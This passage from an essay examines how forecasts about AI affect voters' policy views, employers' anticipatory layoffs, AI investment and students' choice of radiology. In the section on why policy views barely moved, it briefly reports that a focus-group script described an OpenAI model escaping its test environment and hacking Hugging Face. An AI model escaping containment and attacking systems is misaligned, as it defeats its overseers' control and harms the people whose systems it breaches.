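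Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, because fewer people were willing to sign a petition after reading the optimistic and balanced statements. That conclusion does not hold for the pessimistic statement, which had no significant effect. The petitions were real, but while about 43% of participants said they would sign one, only about 3% did. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

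### Why policy views barely moved

People may not have believed the forecasts. The news article on Menon and Zhang's study suggests that the 2060 forecast worried people more because it seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. Those who doubted the earliest date, 2026, were right, because the year is nearly over and AI has not put large numbers of teachers, nurses or legal clerks out of work.

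An experiment is less likely to detect the effect of a forecast if many readers don't believe it. Suppose one reader in five believes the forecast, and believing it makes a person ten points more likely to support retraining. Average support then rises by only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Menon and Zhang would probably have missed an effect that small, even though the belief made a considerable difference to those who held it. Other readers may have learned nothing new, since by autumn 2025 half of the respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey already expected expert-level AI within two years.

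Some evidence suggests that people need more than an expert's word to believe a warning. The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed more plausible to them. Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

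Disbelief cannot be the whole explanation, however. Participants in Zhang's earlier study did revise their beliefs about automation but still did not want different policies. In the focus groups, people supported the proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

A short text may also be too weak to change a political opinion. Battiston and colleagues' follow-up supports this, since any effects of their statements did not last. But brief messages can have large effects on other choices. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Those who watched one about AI displacing workers became less inclined to adopt or recommend AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If managers were ranked by this inclination, that would move one from the middle to about a third of the way up from the bottom.

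Longer exposure does not reliably work better, either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI system tried for two months to influence participants' opinions, including on basic income, with little effect. The managers were deciding about their own workplace and may have had no fixed view on the question. Opinions about basic income, by contrast, depend on older convictions about work, fairness and the state, and people have little reason to abandon those when the expected date of transformative AI changes.

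Some policies already have so much support that it can hardly grow. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The audience chose to attend and there was no control group, so the change is weak evidence about the general public, but it illustrates how a question about agreement can miss a change in how strongly people feel. High existing support is a less likely explanation for the results on basic income, which is more contentious than an off switch.

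Finally, people's policy views may depend on what they think AI will do and to whom, and much less on when. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues grouped people by their beliefs about AI's economic effects. The largest group, 37.5%, thought AI would replace workers' skills, reduce employment and wages, and benefit only firms. Another 33.5% thought it would complement workers, and the rest were sceptical or unsure. Those who expected replacement favoured taxing and regulating AI, while those who expected it to complement workers preferred policies that help people adapt. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the survey covered about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and that these beliefs align with existing party loyalties.

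Those results are correlational, but a planned experiment could test the causal claim. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial with 1,500 participants for the second half of June 2026. Some would watch a video on how technology can substitute for workers, others one on how it can complement them, and the rest one on an unrelated economic theorem. The researchers planned to ask about regulation and redistribution and to record whether participants signed up for training. The registry entry lists no results yet. A positive result would support the idea that the kind of impact matters, but it would not rule out an effect of timing, because the videos do not vary the timeline.

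This explanation fits the most findings. Menon and Zhang changed the date and saw no effect on policy views, while messages about what technology does to workers have sometimes increased demand for restrictions. But the policy questions also bias the results somewhat in its favour. Participants were asked whether the government should do something, and a person who supports retraining can support it equally whether the date is 2030 or 2060. A short timeline should matter more for how urgently people want the policy and what they would give up to get it. None of these experiments had participants rank AI against health care or immigration, or say whether they would change their vote over it, so salience is largely untested.

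### Before and after people feel the change

Another objection is that these experiments came too early. Mass job loss was hypothetical for nearly all participants, and people are bad at imagining hypothetical events. They may also have pictured a chatbot that waits for instructions rather than a system that pursues goals for days without supervision, which might alarm them. If they encounter such a system at work or see friends lose jobs to one, public opinion could change within weeks, as it did about the coronavirus in March 2020.

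The essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* similarly argues that the real political backlash has not started. It cites Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Unemployment of 20% would likely affect voters differently from a text they read in a survey.

The focus groups' reaction to the Hugging Face incident gives this objection some support, since a real event persuaded people whom a prediction had not. But people could use the objection to dismiss any null result by saying that the real change has yet to come. It would be easier to test among people already affected. If AI is the reason firms are hiring fewer young programmers, for example, researchers could check whether those programmers' views on policy have changed more than those of young nurses.

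Even if the objection is right, it does not support the idea that informing the public leads to early preparation. It implies that voters will demand action at about the time the losses arrive, which is too late for measures that take years to put in place. Officials would have to start those measures based on their own forecasts and hope that voters tolerate the cost.

### Do warnings cause panic?

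If accurate forecasts barely change policy views, exaggerated ones may not change them much either. The null results therefore weaken both Bregman's argument and Frazier's claim that public alarm leads to demand for bad laws.

Frazier also fears that forecasts of doom distract people from more ordinary problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

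The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely. The main evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop was not quite statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true.

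This is good evidence that a person can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time. The experiments did not test Frazier's other concern, that such warnings use up legislative time. The closest evidence on officials comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. In an experiment within the survey, a prompt about AI's long-term effects did not significantly change whether officials expected AI to be good or bad for the country by 2100.

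Campaigners who want to mobilise the public have reasons to avoid talk of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction. They work for advocacy and policy organisations, and they tested how to raise concern, not whether people should be more concerned.

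Fear that AI will take jobs may make people withdraw from politics. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace human labour reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future, than those who read that it would create work. Each experiment compared these two messages, so some of the difference may come from the hopeful message raising trust.

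Battiston and colleagues compared a gloomy message with no message and found no fall in willingness to sign a petition. The message came from a fictitious politician who followed the bad news with a promise to protect workers, which may have made action seem worthwhile. In the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, Granulo similarly recommends telling people that AI's effect on work is not fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. Nobody has yet compared the same warning with and without a proposed remedy, which would show whether the remedy keeps people willing to act.

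None of these studies can reproduce months of frightening news, or a politician who campaigns on it. The strongest reaction they measured was among managers. If managers acted on it, warnings about job losses would slow AI adoption in their firms without any new law. That would protect some workers but also delay any productivity gains from AI.

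## Employers and investors acting on what AI may do later

An executive who believes a forecast about AI can freeze hiring this week and announce layoffs next month, much faster than a legislature can act. An anticipatory layoff is a job cut that a firm makes because it expects AI to do the work, before AI is doing it there. Investors also act in advance when they pay for data centres to serve customers who do not exist yet. If employers and investors overestimate AI, workers and savers can lose money without any change in public opinion or law.

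### Cutting jobs in advance

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. Work Forward's newsletter article *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that, in anticipation of AI, 39% had made low to moderate cuts in headcount, 21% had made large cuts, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put into use.

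The press release for the full report, Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), gets the "thirty times" in its title by dividing 60% by 2%. But the 60% includes small cuts, while the 2% covers only large ones. For large cuts alone, the ratio is about ten to one. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, the report describes the 60% as "actual or planned" reductions, so some of those jobs may still have existed when the executives answered.

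The survey used "AI" broadly. Only 9% of organisations said generative AI was their most valuable kind, while 50% named analytical AI, which finds patterns in data, and 40% named rule-based automation, which is decades old. Davenport and Srinivasan founded the Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm whose partner sells AI training, and one of their conclusions is that training pays off.

By contrast, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 90% of executives said AI had had no impact on employment, and almost as many said it had not affected productivity. The two surveys can hardly have covered the same population of firms. Davenport and Srinivasan's respondents were probably keener on AI than most, since 90% said their organisations got at least moderate value from it. Their survey is therefore good evidence that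 anticipatory cuts happen, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that 80% of those who had tried out AI or autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, whether or not the technology was earning a return.

### When a hiring freeze makes sense

A firm can act in advance without overestimating AI. Suppose it is deciding whether to hire a support worker now or wait a year, when it will know whether AI can do the job. Hiring now would earn the firm $5,000 in the first year, but dismissing the worker would cost $20,000 if AI then took over the work. Waiting is better if the chance of AI taking over is above 25%. A firm that puts the chance at 30% should therefore wait, even though it thinks AI probably won't be able to do the job.

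Dixit and Pindyck applied the same logic to factories. It implies that uncertainty about AI can reduce hiring even if nobody's forecast is exaggerated. A firm can easily end a hiring freeze, but layoffs are harder to undo because the people who knew the work have left and may not want to return. The 60% who reported cuts in anticipation of AI therefore took a bigger risk than the 29% who only slowed their hiring.

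Some of those gambles seem to have failed. In research by Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, nearly a third of employers said they had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they had cut, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Some employers said their AI tools had underperformed or needed more human judgement than expected.

Firms have also made errors in the other direction. The consulting firm McKinsey found in its 2026 survey that AI had reduced headcount over the past year by much less than respondents had predicted. Yet Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25% of US business establishments now use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had forecast six months earlier. The samples differ, but together they suggest that businesses underestimated how soon they would use AI and overestimated how many jobs it would let them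 cut. Members of the public who think AI is not very capable but expect it to have a large impact make a similar pair of mistakes.

Layoffs made in anticipation of AI may also reduce the gains firms expect from it. Work Forward notes that some chief executives link layoffs to AI to push the remaining employees to adopt it. A study described in Fortune (2026) suggests that this backfires. Researchers analysed millions of employees' job reviews, along with company results, AI investments and layoff announcements. They found that job cuts made employees feel worse about AI, and that employees' feelings about AI were among the strongest predictors of how productive a firm was when using it.

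### AI washing

Some of these layoffs may have little to do with AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses the term "AI washing" for when executives blame AI for layoffs or hiring freezes that actually have financial causes, such as poor results or overhiring during the pandemic. Work Forward quotes the financial journalist Robert Armstrong as saying that crediting AI sounds better than admitting to a squeeze on profits and is politically safer than blaming the president's tariffs.

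The job cuts at Qantas show how hard it can be to identify a company's motives. In November 2026 the Australian airline announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture, and said it would also move some corporate work overseas. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". If people in another country do the same work for less pay, AI did not replace the Australians, but Qantas could be using AI for some of the work and cheaper labour for the rest.

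It's unclear whether AI layoffs please investors, though executives may think they do. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) notes that early reports found that layoffs raised share prices, but a more recent study found that shares fell over the following months at 56% of companies that announced cuts. That figure is close to what one would expect by chance, and it means little unless we know how similar companies' shares did over the same months.

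A firm may also cut staff to pay for AI, even if AI does none of their work, which is different from both replacement and AI washing. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money that had paid for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. AI does cause such a layoff, because the firm is betting that computing power will be worth more than the employees.

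### How to tell the difference

To explain a particular layoff, it helps to know whether an AI system was already doing the work when the firm made the cut. If not, the firm was either anticipating AI or cutting jobs for another reason. It also helps to know whether the firm later hired for the same role, perhaps abroad, and whether service stayed as good with fewer staff. A firm that cut jobs in anticipation of AI should at least have a plan that names the tasks AI will take over, whereas a firm that used AI as an excuse may not.

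If language models were the main reason the most AI-exposed occupations were struggling, their problems should have worsened mainly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* found that the problems began earlier. Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, raised a related objection to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' evidence on young workers. Half of the apparent job losses had occurred by June 2023, which they thought was too soon for firms across the economy to have reorganised around chatbots. This is a good argument against the idea that AI had already replaced these workers, but it does not rule out anticipation, since firms can stop hiring before they have software that does the work.

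Companies can face legal penalties for misleading claims in official filings, so these should be more reliable than press statements. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) examined the annual reports that large American companies file with regulators and found that AI contributed to less than 10% of restructurings. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

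In March 2025, New York State began asking employers, in the notices they must file before mass layoffs, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, which technology. About a year later, National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports the same result and gives two possible explanations, that AI isn't driving layoffs or that employers aren't reporting accurately. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in the article, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

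Employers may also have left the boxes blank because their layoffs were anticipatory. A firm that lays people off because it expects to automate their work next year may have no technology to name. The notices are strong evidence against the claim that AI has already replaced large numbers of New Yorkers whose employers openly admit it, but readers cannot use them to tell AI washing from anticipatory layoffs. A better form would require employers to state whether the system was in use on the day of the notice, which tasks it did, and who would do the rest.

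### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The announcement didn't show that Klarna had replaced 700 employees or that AI could now do two-thirds of the job, though readers could easily take it to mean either.

Suppose a company receives 2,000 simple chats that take an agent 5 minutes each and 1,000 difficult ones that take 20 minutes each. An AI assistant that handles all the simple chats deals with two-thirds of the total but saves only 10,000 of the 30,000 minutes of work, or a third. The remaining agents would handle only difficult chats, so the company could do badly if it dismissed two-thirds of its agents.

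Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, boasted that the company could "do much more with less". In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered the quality of its service. The company kept its AI assistant but began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna had overestimated how much of the job the assistant could do well. Because it was already using AI, this was not a pure case of AI washing or of anticipation.

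Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI had helped to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". CFO Dive notes that the reduction came after AI agents began handling conversations with customers. This makes it more plausible that AI replaced workers there than at a firm whose system was still being planned.

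Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so Benioff's statement also advertised its own product. The company also said it had moved hundreds of support employees into other jobs, so 4,000 fewer support roles does not mean 4,000 people lost their jobs. Measuring how much of the reduction was due to AI would require knowing how many support cases Salesforce handled before and after, how many people it would have needed without AI, and whether customers were equally satisfied.

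### What the layoff counts measure

By August 2026, executives had become more careful about attributing layoffs to AI. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* reports that the head of Etsy, an online marketplace, said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", while acknowledging that AI was changing the skills it needed. Patreon said its decision to cut 20% of its staff did not reflect a belief that AI could replace people. Microsoft said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had eliminated the month before. Andy Challenger warned that a company could "taint" its reputation if people thought it was working hard to replace its employees with software.

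His firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, compiles the best-known count of AI layoffs by adding up the cuts that US employers announce and recording the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count does not independently measure what caused each cut. The table combines that article's figures for January to July with Giella's totals up to November and the November figures from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

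| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI, monthly average | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 16,100 | 24% |
| August to October | 2,900 | about 7% |
| November | 21,000 | 28% |

Job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell by more than 80% from August to October, although AI had not become less capable. Cuts for all other reasons fell by roughly a quarter. A few large technology companies may have finished their layoffs, but the drop coincided with the change in executives' language, and some employers may have stopped mentioning AI. If so, the count partly measures how acceptable it is to give AI as a reason.

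The rebound in November came largely from outside the technology industry. The companies involved included consumer products makers and insurers, which Challenger said were tying AI and automation to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. It announced these cuts years before it will know how well the technology works, though the multiyear schedule leaves it time to change course.

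Lichtenberg reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs, in its own count, found 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That is a very small share of the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. But the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, using a model meant to include these effects, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

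Goldman expects more layoffs later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the low layoff numbers so far could understate what is coming. A recession would also make AI washing easier, because firms would have financial reasons to cut staff and some would prefer to attribute the cuts to AI.

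### The investment boom

Investors have bet far more money on AI than employers have saved through layoffs. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in and have to cover the difference with savings or borrowing.

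OpenAI depends more heavily on future success because it has no older business to support it. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, barely higher than two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

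Companies around the world are spending more than $1 trillion on AI-related equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Goldman. If these last five years on average, customers would have to pay roughly $200 billion a year for AI just to recover this one year's spending, before covering electricity and staff or leaving any profit. That is four times OpenAI's annual revenue. The gap between required and actual revenue is smaller than these figures suggest, because buildings last much longer than five years and the large technology companies also use AI to improve their advertising and other services. But these companies plan to spend heavily again next year, and they will have to recover that money too.

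### How the public would pay for overbuilding

If the investment turns out to be excessive, many people who never chose to invest in AI would lose money, because pension funds hold shares in the large technology companies. Suppose a fund keeps half its money in shares, and 40% of that is in companies that depend on AI. If these companies lose half their value, the fund loses 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of its value. Pension funds and insurers also lend to companies, so they could lose more if a data-centre developer cannot repay its debts.

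Households could pay higher power bills if planned data centres are never built. An electricity company usually recovers the cost of new power stations and lines from its customers over decades. Suppose it spends $2 billion to supply a group of data centres, but half of them are never built. If a million households cover the $1 billion spent on the unbuilt half over 20 years, each pays an extra $50 a year before interest. Regulators can prevent this by making data-centre companies pay for the power capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

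Governments also give up tax revenue. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 6%, an exemption on $10 billion of equipment costs a state $600 million if the company would have built there anyway. The state gets little in return if the data centre later stands half empty.

The building boom also supports an otherwise weak labour market. Lichtenberg reports that construction employment linked to data centres had grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. In November 2026, total US payrolls fell by 6,000, and the economist Ariane Curtis called data-centre jobs the "one area which continues to be a bright spot". These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and would end sooner if investors lost confidence.

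A collapse in AI investment could cause the layoffs that people fear from AI itself. Construction workers would lose their jobs first. If a recession followed, companies in other industries might make the automation layoffs they tend to save for downturns. Investors would have overestimated AI's profits, but a government that had concluded from the crash that AI was mostly hype would be unprepared for the job losses.

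### What earlier booms left behind

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, like the railway manias that Bregman mentions, left useful infrastructure behind. Companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, and many went bankrupt, but internet companies later used the cable cheaply. The public may benefit from a boom even if the original investors never recover their money.

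An AI bust would probably leave less behind for each dollar spent, because tracks and cables can be useful for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within years. Old chips may not even be worth the electricity they use. The buildings, power lines and power stations would last longer, and developers would still have the models they had trained. But the people who paid for these assets might benefit little from them. For example, cheap computing in 2035 would not compensate someone who retired in 2028 on a smaller pension because of the bust.

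### Does the spending match real progress?

The investment might still be justified, because AI is improving quickly. Businesses are adopting it somewhat faster than they predicted, and another 28.2% of US establishments expect to use it within six months, though some of them will probably be late. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year. If demand keeps growing at that rate and there are too few data centres, customers will have to wait or pay more. Building a data centre and its power supply takes years, so a company that waits until demand is certain will build too late to meet it.

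The evidence on profits is less encouraging. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Running costs were beginning to limit the use of AI at about one in five organisations. Firms may need several years to reorganise around a new technology before it raises their profits, so the gains could still come. But investors who borrowed money need returns before their debts are due.

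AI could become as capable as its makers hope without making them rich. Suppose AI saves its customers $500 billion a year, but several companies sell models that are about equally good. Competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the models, so customers would keep most of the savings and investors might never recover what they spent. The share prices of AI companies would fall even though society would be better off.

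Voters and legislators should be careful about using share prices to judge AI progress. A crash could happen because the technology disappointed, competition was fierce, interest rates rose, or investors had paid too much. People who took it as proof that AI had stalled could underestimate AI just as it became cheaper. High share prices are an equally poor guide to how soon AI will change society, since they can reflect enthusiasm as well as evidence.

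### A market fall after a fictional scenario

In February 2026, Citrini Research, which sells investment analysis, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It describes an imagined June 2028 in which companies have replaced many office workers with AI, those workers spend less, other businesses suffer, and US unemployment has risen above 10%. On the next trading day, 23 February, American share prices fell, including those of software, payment and delivery companies. Investors were also worried about new tariffs that day, so the scenario was not the only possible cause.

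Investors may have had good reason to sell even though the scenario contained no new facts about what AI could do, because a scenario can make them think about a risk they had overlooked. If it convinces them that a 40% loss is five percentage points more likely than they had thought, prices should fall by 0.05 × 40% = 2%. Prices can therefore fall moderately even if investors still think the scenario is very unlikely.

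Some of the worry about software companies had a basis in fact. Work Forward noted in early 2026 that Salesforce's shares had lost 43% of their value in a year. In McKinsey's later survey, nearly a third of organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI coding tools let them build it themselves. Investors had noticed a real change in the behaviour of software companies' customers, though this doesn't show that the price falls were the right size.

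Investors react to AI scenarios more quickly than the voters in survey experiments, who barely changed their policy views after reading expert forecasts. One reason may be that investors can sell within seconds and risk losing money if they sell later than others. A voter who becomes convinced that AI will soon eliminate jobs has to wait for an election, and one vote almost never decides the result.

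### Whose mistake is it?

Executives and investors make most of these decisions, so calling the mistakes public errors is misleading. Most workers have no say in whether their employer cuts jobs in anticipation of AI, and few savers know how much of their pension depends on AI. Teaching voters to judge AI progress more accurately would do little to prevent these mistakes by employers and investors.

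Nor would it be enough for executives to forecast accurately, because they do not bear all the costs. Suppose a firm could cut 50 support jobs that pay $60,000 each, a year before it knows whether AI can do the work. It saves $3 million in wages. If AI turns out to be inadequate, the firm loses $5 million through poor service and rehiring, so it ends up $2 million worse off. If p is the chance that AI can do the work, the cut pays for the firm when

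p × 3 > (1 − p) × 2

which is true whenever p is above 40%. But suppose each worker spends four months finding a new job at the same pay. Together they lose $1 million whether or not the AI works. If we count their loss too, the gain falls to $2 million and the possible loss rises to $3 million, so the cut is worth making only if p is above 60%. An executive who correctly puts the chance at 50% will therefore make a cut that does more harm than good.

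Executives may also have personal reasons to follow the crowd. In a survey of 604 chief executives by the consulting firm BCG, half thought their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. A chief executive in that position may worry more about missing a real change than about cutting too early along with everyone else, so she might make anticipatory cuts even if she privately doubts the forecast.

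Public opinion still has some influence. Axios attributes the change in executives' language to growing anxiety about AI and jobs, and a company that fears for its reputation may cut fewer people. Or it may make the same cuts and say less about AI, in which case public concern would leave people less informed. This is an argument for disclosure rules that do not depend on what a company chooses to tell the press.

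US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Hawley justified it by citing forecasts of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. Sara Jacobs, who co-leads a version in the House of Representatives, said "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent" AI will change the workforce. Both can support the bill because it costs little and would be useful whether or not those forecasts prove right.

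California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September 2026, that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The state must also publish a quarterly summary of these job losses. The law takes effect in July 2027 and leaves the existing penalties and 60 days' notice unchanged. Unless it makes clear whether employers must report layoffs based on what they expect AI to do, California could get as many blank answers as New York.

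## Students choosing or avoiding fields because of AI

Students have to choose a field years before they can work in it, so those who misjudge AI may not find out until they graduate. A company that makes the same mistake can start hiring again within months, as Klarna did. The best-documented case among students is radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, because ten years ago a famous scientist advised against training new radiologists.

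### Hinton's advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet.

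The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether software could learn to read scans, but the number of radiologists a country needs also depends on their other work, how many scans doctors order, and what regulators and insurers allow. Hinton went straight from predicting what the software could do to concluding what its impact would be. Gans remembers no objections from the other scientists on stage, and he found the argument compelling himself at the time.

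### How many students stayed away

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2018 survey of 322 students from Canada's medical schools. Seventy ranked radiology first. Ridley, in *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*, reports that the number rose to 84 when the researchers asked students to rank the specialties again as if AI were not a consideration. So 14 of the 84, or one in six, had apparently dropped radiology as their first choice because of AI. Among the 133 students who put radiology in their top three, 29% thought AI would replace radiologists, but 68% thought it would reduce the demand for them.

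Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee found the same proportion in the United States when they surveyed 463 students at 32 medical schools in early 2020 for *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*. Of these students, 17.7% ranked radiology first, but 21.4% would have done so without AI, according to Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*. Students who had heard about AI from classmates, relatives or practising radiologists were more likely to have moved radiology down their list.

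Both results depend on very few people, 14 in Canada and about 17 in the United States. More than 40% of the Canadian respondents had radiology in their top three, so the survey probably attracted students who already cared about the subject. It is also hard for students to say what they would have chosen without AI. Still, the two surveys produced almost the same result in different countries, and a British survey, *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, found that about half of 484 students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI.

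A newer survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents (doctors training in a specialty) suggests that the fear has lessened but not disappeared. The medical technology company RT Medical reports that only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty. Among those interested in radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. People who thought AI would reduce demand for radiologists were 50% less likely to be interested in the field. RT Medical concludes that this belief alone is enough to redirect careers, but a lack of interest could also lead to the belief, since students who never liked radiology have little reason to question a pessimistic forecast about it.

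### Did the forecast cause the shortage?

The United States now has too few radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open positions in May 2026 and average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Hinton's prediction may have contributed to the shortage. A radiology resident who wrote about it in The New Republic in 2024 knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such forecasts.

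Applications to radiology fell about a decade ago, but not for long. Amita Kamath, who runs a residency programme in New York, said in RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* that applications there had doubled from 600 to 1,200 in her seven years as director. The decline had also started before Hinton spoke. *Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Diagnostic Radiology*, based on a survey from summer 2017, describes a steady fall in first-choice applicants over the previous decade. Interest has slipped since peaking in 2023, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*, but applicants still filled 97.6% of the 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026.

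When nearly every residency place is filled, another student usually takes the place of one who is scared off. The forecast may have changed who became a radiologist, but it could have reduced the total number only if places had stayed empty or programmes had cut them, and programmes added places instead. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a Yale study which found that yearly residency places rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025, from 1,090 to 1,449. The number of practising radiologists grew by only 12% between 2010 and 2022, and the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

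The dates also make Hinton's advice an unlikely cause, because the ratio was flat before the advice could have had much effect on it. A student choosing a specialty when he spoke would have needed a year of general medicine, four years of radiology residency and usually another year or two of specialised training, so she would have started work in about 2023, after the Yale figures end.

Three other causes explain the shortage better. One is limited funding for training, which comes largely from the federal government. RSNA, a society of radiologists, says the number of training positions has stayed relatively flat for 30 years. That is hard to reconcile with the 33% increase, unless RSNA means only federally funded positions and hospitals paid for the extra ones themselves.

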